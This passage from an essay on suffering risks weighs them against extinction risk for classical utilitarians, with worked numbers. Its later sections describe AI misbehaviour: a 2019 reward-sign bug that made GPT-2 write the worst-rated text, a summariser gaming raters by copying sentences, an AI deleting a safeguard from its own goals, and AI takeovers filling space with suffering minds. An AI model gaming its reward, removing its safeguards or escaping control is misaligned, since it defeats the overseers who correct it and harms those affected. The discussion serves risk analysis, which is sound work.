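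Althaus and Gloor also argued that far more arrangements of matter are seriously bad than highly valuable, so accidents should produce bad ones more often. Their example was a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from particles and may last only a moment. Many people wouldn't care much whether such a brain felt a few seconds of intense happiness, because the happiness has no connection to a life or to anything the brain wanted from the world. But they might be very concerned if it were in agony.

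A classical utilitarian cares equally about both brains if their feelings are equally intense. Anyone who discounts the happy brain but not the suffering one gives suffering extra weight, even if they describe this as a view about what makes happiness valuable.

The argument needs evidence that indifferent processes produce more suffering than happiness to pass the one-to-one test. Althaus and Gloor pointed to evolution, which is indifferent to suffering and has produced vast amounts of it in wild animals. They called this weak support. It is a single case, and if Shulman was right that natural selection made pain stronger than pleasure to keep animals alive, artificial minds need not share the imbalance.

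The answer affects which measures are worth taking. *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of a talk by Daniel, gives the toy example of ensuring that an AI that escapes control at least doesn't create extra sentient simulations or programs. Suppose the AI would otherwise create 10³⁰ happy minds and 10³⁰ suffering ones, all with equally intense feelings. On a symmetric view, preventing all of them is worth nothing, but preventing only the suffering ones is worth 10³⁰ units.

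### The narrow target

Althaus and Gloor's main argument about tractability was that avoiding very bad outcomes could be easier than reaching the best ones. They compared utopia to a bullseye, because creating vast happiness without also causing vast suffering takes a great deal of control over the future. Avoiding the worst outcomes takes less control, they argued, because almost any other outcome will do.

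But if a target is easy to hit, extra effort may achieve little. Suppose the worst outcomes cover 2% of the board and the darts land at random. Then 98% of throws already avoid them, so even perfect aim would change the result of only the remaining 2%. If the bullseye also covers 2% of the board, perfect aim would turn the other 98% of throws into hits. The break-even condition depends on how much probability the next unit of effort shifts, which we can't infer from the target's size.

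If the worst outcomes instead make up half of all possible outcomes, their probability can be reduced by much more, but avoiding them is no longer a wide target.

Unlikely disasters can still be cheap to prevent. Most houses won't catch fire this year, but a smoke alarm is still worth buying because it is cheap and wakes people up. The number of ways a house could avoid burning down doesn't change that. Similarly, to show that s-risk work is tractable, people have to identify measures and explain how they would work.

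The image also compares a very specific good outcome with a broad class of bad ones. Few futures count as utopia because the standard is so high, but a universe deliberately filled with as much agony as possible is just as specific. Fairly good futures might be as common as fairly bad ones, and on a symmetric view they count for just as much. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse later used the idea of a narrow target to support a different priority, making good futures better.

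### Are bad states simpler than good ones?

The best defence of the narrow-target argument is that bad states need fewer conditions than good ones. DiGiovanni suggests that a utopia requires many desirable conditions, whereas a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition, so it might be easier to prevent. 80,000 Hours mentions a similar idea in a footnote to its profile of s-risks: a flourishing future may require justice or beauty as well as happiness, while extreme suffering seems bad on many worldviews.

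If a flourishing future needs five independent things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of getting all five is about 33%. A terrible future may need just one thing, a vast number of minds in agony, and it stays terrible even if those minds live in a just society with beautiful buildings.

Whether this helps a symmetric view depends on how much happiness is worth without the other conditions. Some people think a life of constant bliss with no friends, freedom or knowledge of the outside world has little value, but that a life of constant agony in the same circumstances is terrible. For them, happiness has its full value only in the right setting while suffering is fully bad in any setting, so happiness doesn't always offset an equal amount of suffering.

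Other people might give the bliss its full value and count friendship and freedom as further goods. Their view can be symmetric, but like classical utilitarianism, it makes a simple good future as easy to describe as a simple bad one.

A classical utilitarian can still accept a factual version of the claim. People and animals need several things at once to live happily, such as food, health and safety, and losing any one can make them miserable. If minds that arise as by-products of an AI's goals are similar, most of them may suffer, which would make such accidents bad on balance. Nobody knows whether digital minds would be like this.

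Even if suffering is simple, it may not be easy to prevent. Removing one condition is enough if mass suffering depends on it, but if any of a dozen failures could cause mass suffering, people have to guard against all of them.

DiGiovanni also gives a more specific reason to expect progress with AI. Making an AI reliably do what its users intend is a hard technical problem, especially bringing the chance of failure close to zero, but preventing an AI from causing mass suffering may require solving only parts of that problem. He adds that these parts deserve priority only if they are difficult or obscure enough that other researchers might not solve them anyway. This kind of claim could establish tractability on a symmetric view, because it concerns what a given amount of research can achieve.

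### Why the worst risks need not come first

Daniel opened his talk with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt has to persuade Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel didn't expect this exact story to come true, but he thought many plausible futures resembled it or were worse.

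Daniel compared risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how badly they affect each one). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Extinction affects every future generation and removes everything of value. He placed s-risks beyond extinction on both scales, because they could affect beings across the universe and make their lives worse than not existing.

Even so, he rejected the argument that the worst risks must come first, because it leaves out probability, tractability and neglectedness. He didn't attribute that argument to anyone.

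The argument could instead start from a moral principle that gives special importance to preventing the worst outcomes, whatever else one expects to happen. Classical utilitarianism has no such principle. Daniel thought one would give people additional reasons to focus on s-risks, but he set it aside.

In the questions after the talk, he gave a factual reason to concentrate on the worst cases. Most deaths from wars and epidemics come from a few extreme ones, and future suffering might follow the same pattern. For example, a 10% chance of 1 unit of suffering adds 0.1 to the expected total, while a 1% chance of 1,000 units adds 10.

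This argument gives no extra weight to suffering, so a classical utilitarian can accept it. But it only helps us choose which suffering to prevent. Expected happiness may also be concentrated in a few extraordinary futures, as Althaus and Gloor believed. If so, the same reasoning supports trying to bring about those futures.

### Are s-risks about as likely as extinction from AI?

Daniel claimed that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". He admitted that suffering on a cosmic scale had at first struck him as absurd. But people tend to judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate events that have never happened.

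He thought s-risks would most plausibly involve two technologies, superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel. His audience already took superintelligent AI seriously. On artificial minds, he said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, and that researchers had published a roadmap for emulating a human brain on a computer.

A sceptic might still think that such a specific outcome would happen only if someone wanted it. Daniel answered by distinguishing three routes:

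- **Accident.** People might fail to notice that the artificial minds they create are suffering, or an AI might create suffering minds because they help it achieve an unrelated goal.
- **Conflict.** Agents competing for resources might cause suffering that none of them wants. Matt, for example, tortures Greta to make her obey and has no interest in her pain for its own sake. Most wars have a similar explanation.
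- **Malice.** Someone might build an AI that aims to create suffering, or deliberately create large numbers of suffering minds. Daniel thought this very unlikely and only a tiny part of the problem.

The first two routes require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect, so Daniel concluded that anyone who fears extinction from AI but not s-risks should have to explain why they treat the two risks differently.

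Suppose there is a 10% chance that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone. For the same AI to cause astronomical suffering, digital minds must be able to suffer, the AI must create vast numbers of them, and many of them must suffer severely. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of astronomical suffering is 1.25%, one eighth the probability of extinction.

If the suffering must also outweigh any happiness the AI creates, and there is a 50% chance that it does, the probability falls to about 0.6%. Conflicts between AIs and mistreatment of digital minds by humans would add to the total probability of s-risks. With different estimates, s-risks could be almost as likely as extinction or a thousand times less likely. S-risks need no extra technology, but this shows only that they are possible.

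80,000 Hours guessed that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, which seems to contradict Daniel. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Daniel's definition of s-risks includes mostly happy futures that contain vast suffering. But in the talk he also described s-risks as worse than extinction, and he and 80,000 Hours do disagree about how likely those outcomes are.

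Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, gave reasons for and against expecting s-risks. They might be very unlikely because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, and there may be strong incentives to prevent such disasters. But better technology lets people do more of whatever they want, including harm, and large-scale suffering has happened before, as in slavery and factory farming. Hilton also warned that the likelihood of s-risks was hard to know because so few people had studied them. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", while its "core problems" included loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics.

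DiGiovanni also concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, even though he wrote his guide for the organisation that Daniel had represented. He says this limits the value of s-risk work for people who expect the future to be very good. He adds that classical utilitarians may reasonably prioritize a flourishing future if s-risks are improbable enough.

Daniel, Hilton and DiGiovanni give no numerical estimates, and "much less likely" could have different implications for a symmetric view depending on the probability. In the earlier invented example, extinction has a scale of 1. A terrible outcome with a badness of 100 has the same scale if its probability is 1%. If its probability is 0.01%, its scale is 0.01, and s-risk work would have to remove a share of its target risk 100 times as large as the share extinction work removes to do equal good.

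### Acting on tiny probabilities

If s-risks are very unlikely, putting them first may look like Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal salvation justifies believing in God, because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is finite. In a modern variation called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises to return an infinite sum tomorrow. If there is any chance that he is honest, the expected gain is infinite, yet paying him seems foolish.

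Very large finite numbers cause a similar problem. A one in 10²⁰ chance of preventing 10³⁵ miserable lives has the same expected value as preventing 10¹⁵ such lives for certain.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges that any threshold seems arbitrary, but argues that s-risks are probably too likely to ignore. It reasons that s-risks could come about in many ways, that technology keeps creating new ones, and that a disaster affecting even a tiny fraction of an enormous population could cause astronomical suffering.

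The mechanisms are also familiar, since cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. According to DiGiovanni, people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020.

The conclusion can depend on whether one applies the threshold to each route or to all of them together. Suppose someone ignores anything less likely than one in a million and considers 1,000 routes, each with a probability of one in two million. If they check the routes one at a time, they will ignore all of them, even though the chance that one of them happens is one in 2,000 if no two can happen together.

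Daniel replied to the comparison with Pascal by pointing to the evidence. Pascal had no good reason to think one kind of hell was more likely than its rivals, so a god who punishes belief would cancel out one who punishes unbelief. Worries about s-risks draw on scientific theories and on knowledge of how wars and factory farming arise, so some outcomes can be more probable than their opposites. On a symmetric view, the opposite of accidental mass suffering is accidental mass happiness, and there is still little evidence about which is more likely.

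A risk can also be likely enough to take seriously without being the top priority. A probability of one in a thousand is above most reasonable thresholds for ignoring a risk, but it is a hundred times smaller than a 10% chance of extinction.

Even if s-risks are fairly likely, one person's work may have only a tiny chance of preventing one. A year of work might lower the probability by one in ten million. People who work to prevent extinction face the same problem, so a classical utilitarian who ignores all such chances has to give up most individual work on either risk.

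## 2018 to 2022: whether the future is good on balance, and whether that settles anything

The value of preventing extinction depends on the average value of the futures in which humanity survives. From 2018, several writers tried to work out whether that average is positive.

### Gloor's four futures

In 2018 Lukas Gloor, who had co-written the 2016 essay on s-risks, compared four possible futures. He stipulated that they all last equally long.

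- Business as usual: Earth remains the only known place with suffering, and life goes on as it does now. Some people live in extreme poverty, factory farms stay open, and most wild animals die before they can reproduce.
- Astronomical suffering: space settlement creates a vast population, 90% of whom suffer at medium intensity and 10% of whom suffer strongly or unbearably. There is little or no happiness.
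- Small paradise: nobody suffers and everyone is happier than anyone can be today, but civilisation stays on Earth.
- Astronomical paradise: the same happy civilisation spreads across many galaxies and uses their resources to create flourishing lives.

Gloor then supposed that business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% probability. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise, and another would make astronomical suffering less likely. If, to use invented numbers, business as usual contains one unit of suffering and astronomical suffering contains a billion, the paradise project prevents 0.1 units of expected suffering. If the other project lowers the probability of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9%, it prevents about 10 million units, 100 million times as much.

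This comparison leaves out the happiness in the paradise, because Gloor was explaining what people who focus on suffering should do. To see how a classical utilitarian should judge the four futures, suppose the two astronomical ones each contain a billion minds. On a scale from 0 to 10, let medium suffering have an intensity of 3, unbearable suffering 10, and the happiness of paradise 10. The average suffering is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10, or 3.7.

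| Future | Value at one to one | Value if suffering counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | −3.7 billion | −37 billion |
| Business as usual | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Small paradise | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Astronomical paradise | +10 billion | +10 billion |

The largest gap is between the small paradise and the astronomical one when suffering and happiness count equally, but between astronomical suffering and business as usual when suffering counts ten times as much. With these numbers, the two gaps are equal when suffering counts 2.7 times as much as happiness.

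The classical utilitarian's larger gap results partly from how Gloor described the scenarios. The people in the astronomical paradise use their resources to produce as much value as they can, while most minds in the terrible future suffer only moderately. If every mind in the terrible future suffered at intensity 10, the two gaps would be the same size when happiness and suffering are weighed one to one.

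Gloor called a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, its holders should mainly try to make bad things less likely, and "upside-focused" if they should mainly try to bring about very good futures. A reader objected that these labels hide what people value. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness agrees with a classical utilitarian about almost every outcome, but could be in the same category as someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh suffering. Gloor replied that practical recommendations fall into roughly two clusters whatever the underlying values. He classed classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thought there was more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. He would have classed it as downside-focused given enough evidence that the future would be terrible and that attempts to fill it with happiness would fail.

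Gloor also thought a realistic astronomical paradise, with some suffering but nearly as much happiness as possible, was about 40 times less likely than space settlement with much less happiness. His own reasoning suggested a factor of about 100, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic. He thought destructive competition was hard to overcome and humans had a poor record of foresight. He might raise the chance of a utopia, given space settlement, to as much as 10% if he saw better signs, such as many countries outlawing factory farming within a few decades.

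The factor of 40 compares the near-ideal future with all less happy futures, including mediocre and fairly good ones. Gloor thought that outcomes as bad as his astronomical suffering scenario were also very rare. At odds of 40 to 1, the near-ideal future has a probability of about 2.4% if humanity or its successors settle space. If that future is worth +100, it adds about 2.4 to the average. The other futures would have to average about −2.5 or worse before a classical utilitarian should regret space settlement.

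When another reader asked for probabilities, Gloor said that extremely good outcomes seemed much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones. He thought it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad outcomes as equally likely.

### Expected ratios and exchange rates

In 2016, Althaus and Gloor compared the expected ratio of happiness to suffering with a person's exchange rate. The current names for these quantities seem to come from Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018). A person's E-ratio is the amount of good they expect in the future for each unit of bad, and their N-ratio, or normative ratio, is their exchange rate.

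If the expected amounts of good and bad are *G* and *B*, the future is worth *G* − *N* × *B*. This is positive when *G*/*B*, the E-ratio, is greater than *N*. Dividing by *G* gives the value of the future as a share of the good in it:

> value of the future ÷ good in the future = 1 − *N*/*E*

| E-ratio | Share at an exchange rate of one to one | Share at an exchange rate of ten to one |
|---|---|---|
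| 1 | 0% | −900% |
| 2 | 50% | −400% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Two classical utilitarians with E-ratios of 10 and 1,000 would nearly agree about the importance of survival but disagree greatly about how much s-risk work could achieve, as in the earlier comparison of a million to one with 19 to 1.

The million-to-one ratio that Althaus and Gloor rejected was an E-ratio. They added in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that such a number is meaningless unless the person giving it explains how they compare happiness with suffering.

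Gloor thought a view would become downside-focused if it made reducing extreme suffering about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating the best possible happiness. He stressed that this estimate was very rough. Even so, Gloor, who worked on s-risks and sympathised with suffering-focused ethics, believed that the facts alone left a classical utilitarian far from sharing his priorities.

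Althaus proposed measuring N-ratios with questions such as how many people living in a utopia a new world would need before you would choose to create it, if it would also contain 100 people in extreme suffering. He expected the answers to vary with the kind of suffering. No single exchange rate describes the values of his imaginary respondent Anna, who wants many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, but only an hour in return for a week of depression.

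Caviola, Althaus and colleagues studied such judgements directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which examined how people judge the value of different populations. In the discussion thread *The psychology of population ethics*, a commenter noted that the average participant gave suffering more weight than happiness but also thought it good to create neutral lives, which the commenter considered inconsistent. Results like these might persuade someone to change their exchange rate between happiness and suffering, but they don't help a person who keeps a one-to-one rate predict how the future will go.

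Althaus also warned that comparing the two ratios does not settle what to work on. Even someone with a high E-ratio and a low N-ratio might do more good by raising the chance of the very best futures than by preventing extinction.

### The case that preventing extinction does good

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz made the most detailed case that the future is good on balance. They assumed that adding a being with a good life makes the world better and adding one with a bad life makes it worse. They argued that most of the expected value or disvalue lies in futures where humanity or its descendants settle space, because those futures contain the most beings.

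They first extrapolated from the present, and found the result unclear. Most people seem to have more positive than negative emotions, but farmed animals fare badly and wild animals may too. In a 2022 review of the question, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues reported an estimate that animals outnumber humans by between 15,000 and 5.2 million to one, even after discounting for the chance that animals feel nothing or feel less than humans. If that estimate is right, whether today's world is good on balance depends almost entirely on the welfare of animals, which nobody can measure well.

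Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore put more weight on what future agents will want. Our descendants will probably be more intelligent, know more, and have more time to think about ethics. If so, their concern for others should resemble the concern we would have after careful reflection, and better technology will help them act on it. Powerful beings can look after themselves and cooperate, while powerless ones, such as sentient AI tools, depend on how others treat them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected more people to try to make powerless beings happy than to make them suffer.

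They added several arguments that might persuade even a reader who expects human settlement of space to cause more harm than good:

- If humans die out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse.
- The universe might already contain a great deal of suffering, which our descendants could relieve.
- Most disasters that could kill everyone are more likely to kill many people and leave survivors. Preventing those disasters also protects the survivors' descendants from worse values and less cooperation.
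- Work against extinction often requires international coordination, which helps with other problems.

A classical utilitarian needs these extra arguments much less than someone focused on suffering. If future agents create far more happiness than suffering, survival is already good when the two are weighed equally, whether or not those agents rescue anyone on other planets.

### DiGiovanni's reply

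In 2021 Anthony DiGiovanni, who later wrote the beginner's guide to s-risks, published a long critique. He accepted that reducing extinction risk probably has positive expected value on utilitarian views that recognise only one kind of value, such as happiness, and do not give suffering much more weight than happiness. His main objection was that people have good reasons to reject such views.

DiGiovanni appealed to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a thought experiment from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that compares two worlds. The first has 10 billion people with perfect lives, each worth +100, for a total of 1 trillion. The second has 100 billion people with miserable lives, each worth −100, and 100 trillion people with lives barely worth living, each worth +0.2. Its total is −10 trillion plus 20 trillion, or +10 trillion, so a classical utilitarian has to prefer it. DiGiovanni found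 it much more plausible that a world of perfect lives is never worse than one that contains any number of purely miserable lives.

This may be a good reason to abandon classical utilitarianism, but it doesn't give classical utilitarians any reason to think that the future will be bad. Giving suffering moderately more weight doesn't avoid the problem either. Even if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, enough barely good lives still outweigh the misery, so DiGiovanni preferred stronger views on which no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

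His factual arguments can lower a classical utilitarian's estimate of how good the future will be. He imagined someone in 1921 predicting that humans would not cause much more suffering in the decades ahead because of moral progress. Factory farming would have proved that person badly wrong. Artificial minds may be even harder to empathise with than animals, so people might repeat the mistake with them.

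DiGiovanni also doubted that future agents' approval of their world would show that it was good. A species or culture that thought life was not worth the suffering would tend to die out, so the survivors will probably favour existence and expansion whether or not that view is justified. He also used the argument that suffering may be simpler to produce than a flourishing world.

The argument about rescuing other planets shows how sensitive the estimates are to their assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would endorse as altruistic as on directly opposed aims. In their model, humanity's survival then reduces suffering overall. DiGiovanni considered 10 to 1 the highest ratio anyone could justify. Changing only that number in the model makes survival increase suffering overall. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish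 between these ratios for a civilisation that does not yet exist.

His condition for the argument about aliens generalizes Tomasik's earlier example. If aliens would settle the same space with probability *p* and do *x* times as much harm as humans, human survival reduces harm only if *p* × *x* is greater than 1.

Classical utilitarians who expect human settlement to be good have to make the opposite adjustment. If aliens have a 50% chance of replacing humans and would create half as much value, human survival adds only 75% of what it would add in an otherwise empty universe.

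DiGiovanni's last point is that even if preventing extinction has positive expected value, some other project may have a higher one. This does not depend on how anyone weighs suffering. Brauner conceded something similar in a discussion, saying that widening people's moral concern for other beings might be more promising than preventing extinction.

### Pessimism without extra weight on suffering

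Jacy Reese Anthis reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2022 essay for the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people's moral concern extends to animals and digital minds. He counted a unit of good and a unit of bad equally and accepted that adding good lives improves the world, so his pessimism came from what he believed about the facts.

Anthis listed more than twenty arguments and scored how strongly each counted for or against the future being good. The arguments for included past moral progress, people's general wish for good outcomes, and the benefits of cooperation. The arguments against included humanity's treatment of animals, threats between rival powers, and the possibility that most future minds will have no power to protect themselves. He then combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%,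 weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

He warned readers not to take these numbers too seriously. Several of the arguments overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Adding up the scores is also a problem in itself, because an argument's strength doesn't measure how good or bad the future it concerns would be. Most of the arguments could point to a bad future even though the average is good, as in the lottery where five tickets worth +100 outweigh eighty worth −1.

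One member of Pilz's group used this kind of reasoning to conclude that the future was probably good, even though the group was writing for a contest in which teams criticised influential claims and had agreed to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz before doing most of the research. He thought almost all of the future's expected value comes from extreme cases in which a very capable AI deliberately creates as much value or as much disvalue as possible, and he found it hard to imagine anyone building an AI to create disvalue.

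Another member, Aaron Bergman, argued that no amount of happiness could compensate for a week of the worst conceivable torture. He said that a utilitarian who puts happiness and suffering on the same scale could still reach this conclusion. But at a one-to-one exchange rate, any amount of suffering can be offset by an equal amount of happiness. Bergman's view gives some suffering unlimited extra weight, so it does not weigh the two equally.

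The five members ended up with different levels of confidence that reducing extinction risk does good. One said 85%, another 50%, and a third 55% assuming classical utilitarianism. The member who had emphasised extreme cases said 95% for reducing the risk of extinction from AI and 75% for other causes. Bergman was 30% confident that pressing a button that only lowered extinction risk would do good, but 75% confident that real projects to prevent extinction would, mostly because work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) also reduces s-risks.

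Gloor later estimated a less than 10% chance that the wisest people in effective altruism, after studying the question for a full year, would conclude that the future is bad in expectation under symmetric or nearly symmetric classical utilitarianism. He was predicting what careful people would conclude, which is not quite the same as estimating the probability that the future is bad. Gloor did not expect the typical future to be great, and he considered symmetric utilitarianism to be at the far edge of defensible views. His estimate deserves some weight because it favours a position he did not hold.

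Someone unsure whether the future will be good might still argue for survival because it keeps options open. If our descendants discover that the future will be bad, they can decide not to settle space. Anthis objected that this assumes future people will use their options well, which pessimists dispute, and that nobody may be able to call back self-copying probes once a civilisation has sent them to other stars. Gloor added that the option to stop is most likely to exist in a world run by careful and compassionate people, which would already have avoided most bad futures and so would have the least use for it. He still thought the option had some value, since such people might learn something important that nobody knows today.

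### Would the civilisations that expand fastest care about suffering?

Competition could make large futures worse than most people's values would suggest. One civilisation might want to create happiness and avoid suffering, while another wants to create happiness and doesn't mind suffering at all. The first has to spend time and resources making sure its expansion doesn't cause suffering, while the second can settle new galaxies immediately. If they compete for the same space, the second will tend to control more of it. The same process could happen within one civilisation if its less cautious members lead the way into space.

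A cautious civilisation might settle space first and think about suffering later. This would work for some decisions, such as how to design happy minds, but it would not help with worker programs that suffer during the expansion or with conflicts that break out before anyone has prepared for them.

On a symmetric view, the damage could be small. Suppose the careless civilisation settles 100 galaxies, each with 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, for a total value of 900. The careful one settles only 90, each with 10 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering, for a total of 891. A classical utilitarian should slightly prefer the careless civilisation. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the careless civilisation has a value of 0 and the careful one has a value of 810.

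The argument also weakens the claim that humans would manage space better than aliens. If expansion favours the same values everywhere, the human and alien civilisations that spread the furthest may be similar. Preventing human extinction then matters less, because a similar alien civilisation might eventually fill the same space.

Classical utilitarians can also favour s-risk work. If the people who control the future will create happiness without encouragement but neglect suffering, effort today may achieve more by reducing suffering. In the example, the careless civilisation leaves 100 units of suffering that it has no wish to prevent.

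How much weight this deserves depends on how strong the competition is. A government or AI with no rivals could take as long as it liked to plan a careful expansion. The fastest civilisations might also care about neither happiness nor suffering and want only to spread, in which case nobody can rely on them to create happiness either.

### Why a bad future would not put s-risks first

For a classical utilitarian, a bad or barely good future would weaken the case for preventing extinction, with an exception for AI. That wouldn't be enough to make s-risks the top priority, though the two claims are easy to confuse in this debate.

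The exception arises because an AI that kills everyone may go on to settle space itself. Gloor contrasted this with a pandemic or a nuclear war, which sets technology back. He thought a large disaster of that kind had at least an 80% chance of only delaying space settlement, but if it did kill everyone, it would probably prevent both the good and the bad that settlement brings. An AI with goals unrelated to human values might still fill space with suffering minds. So preventing an AI takeover could do good even if the average human future were slightly bad, as long as the AI's future would be worse.

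None of these writers recommended making extinction more likely. Gloor and DiGiovanni, who took the possibility of a bad future very seriously, argued against doing so. DiGiovanni warned that such attempts could cause other global disasters and would discredit the effort to reduce suffering.

A classical utilitarian who expects the future to be bad on balance would no longer favour preventing extinction, but would still have to weigh s-risk work against other ways of improving the future. Anthis wanted to move resources towards reducing what he called quality risks, meaning anything that could make the lives of future individuals worse. These include s-risks, but also cases where lives that could have been wonderful turn out barely worth living. Other projects could aim to make good futures even better.

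Baumann explained why the debate keeps returning to the average. Asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains leads people to treat extinction as the default problem, because extinction removes the whole future. Baumann asked what extra resources can change, which reveals a gap in Gloor's reason for calling classical utilitarianism upside-focused. There may well be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent in total, but the next year of work affects only a tiny part of either.

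The comparison can favour reducing suffering even in an excellent future. Gloor described a future in which 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If everyone's feelings are equally intense, this future is worth 98% of a perfect one, and making the unhappy 1% happy would add the remaining 2%. A classical utilitarian would therefore prefer a project to help that 1% over a project to prevent extinction if its chance of success is more than 49 times as large. If a year of work on extinction has a one in a million chance of saving humanity, a year of work on helping the 1% would need a chance of success above about one in 20,000.

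Even if the future is bad on balance, a classical utilitarian may have more reason to increase happiness than to reduce suffering. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness and 200 units of suffering, and the suffering comes from thousands of separate causes that nobody today can do much about. A year spent reducing the suffering cuts it by one part in ten million, or 0.00002 units. A year spent spreading the happiness further increases it by one part in 100,000, or 0.001 units. The classical utilitarian should therefore work on happiness, because a year of that work does 50 times as much good.

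The average provides some evidence about where effort will be useful, since a likely catastrophe is a larger problem than an unlikely one. It also matters whether work on one problem makes another worse. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together, partly because reducing one risk may increase another.

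## From 2018: work on AI meant to prevent the worst outcomes

How much people can reduce s-risks depends on the measures available. Since about 2018, researchers have developed specific measures against three dangers from advanced AI: errors that turn an AI's goals against its designers' intentions, conflicts between powerful agents, and cruelty in AIs or the people who control them.

Preventing these dangers is a promising priority on a symmetric view because they are unlikely to produce enough happiness to offset the suffering. Worker programs might be happy as often as miserable, but a sadistic ruler or an AI with a reversed goal would produce mostly suffering.

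### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are almost what its designers intended, but with an error that makes the outcome much worse than if the AI were indifferent. DiGiovanni explains that most possible AI goals give suffering no special importance, so an AI pursuing them has no reason to create suffering for its own sake. But an AI trained to reduce suffering has to keep track of it, and a mistake in training could make the AI increase it instead. An AI could also have a flawed idea of happiness and fill the universe with miserable minds that it classifies as happy.

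Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI came across a low-stakes version of this error, which they reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in ways that people liked. In one task, people read four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. A second model learned from these choices to predict how people would rate new text, and GPT-2 then practised writing text with high predicted ratings. A penalty kept it from drifting into gibberish that happened to score well:

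> training score = predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text

A change to the code reversed the sign of the rating, so GPT-2 learned to write what people would rate worst. The bug also affected the penalty for unnatural text, in a way that kept the output fluent. Reversing the whole score would have rewarded unnatural text and produced nonsense. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

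Another failure in the same project was more ordinary because it produced mediocre summaries rather than the opposite of good ones. The researchers told raters to penalize inaccurate or repetitive summaries but didn't mention copying. One model ended up copying whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, which the researchers hadn't wanted, and raters usually preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

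The reversed model shows that a small mistake can make an AI competently pursue the worst outcome, but not how often this would happen in a powerful AI. Developers have strong commercial reasons to catch a reversed sign, since nobody would buy a product that does the opposite of what they want. To cause an s-risk, the error would have to survive testing or appear after people had lost the ability to correct the AI. A flawed idea of happiness is more likely to survive testing than a reversed sign, because the AI's behavior could look good for a long time.

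Preventing a near miss can be worth more to a classical utilitarian than preventing an equally likely indifferent AI. Suppose success is worth +100, an indifferent AI that leaves an empty universe is worth 0, and a near miss is worth −100. Correcting an error that would turn a success into a near miss gains 200. Turning an indifferent AI into a success gains 100, and so does replacing a near miss with a harmless failure worth 0.

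### Keeping designs away from the worst failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a safeguard called "hyperexistential separation", the principle that an AI's design should be very different from any that would lead to an outcome worse than everyone's death. An AI that contains an exact description of human values violates this principle, because reversing one sign would make it pursue the opposite of everything people value.

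Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to the AI's goals. Designers could specify that the worst possible outcome, worse than any amount of suffering, is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If an error then reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But he thought a capable AI would realize that the paper was a danger only because its own goals mentioned it, and would delete that part of its goals.

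He preferred to give early advanced AIs limited tasks and no full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. An AI that avoids every side effect its operators haven't approved would avoid causing suffering without needing a concept of suffering.

Yudkowsky's ethics isn't suffering-focused, and he hopes AI will eventually help create a flourishing future. His principle requires only the belief that some futures are worse than extinction, so people who weigh happiness and suffering equally can accept it.

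Developers have generally gone in the other direction. They now routinely train language models on human ratings, as OpenAI did in 2019, which gives the models detailed information about what people dislike. Ordinary safety work therefore can't be relied on to produce the separation Yudkowsky wanted, although it does improve testing for errors.

Separation could also lower the chance of a wonderful future, which matters more to a classical utilitarian than to someone focused on suffering. Suppose an AI with a full description of human values has a 50% chance of creating a future worth +100 and a 1% chance of a near miss worth −100, giving it an expected value of 49. A more limited AI has no chance of a near miss but only a 48% chance of the wonderful future, so its expected value is 48. A classical utilitarian should choose the first design. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness,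 the first design's expected value falls to 40 and the limited one is better. This drawback would be smaller if people could use the limited AI first and build a more ambitious one later, once they knew how to do so safely.

### How conflict causes harm that nobody wants

The Center on Long-Term Risk has focused on conflict. In the preface to a research agenda that it began posting online in December 2019, it described s-risks from conflict as among the most important, tractable and neglected. It was especially worried that powerful AIs, or people with AI assistance, would make threats against altruistic values.

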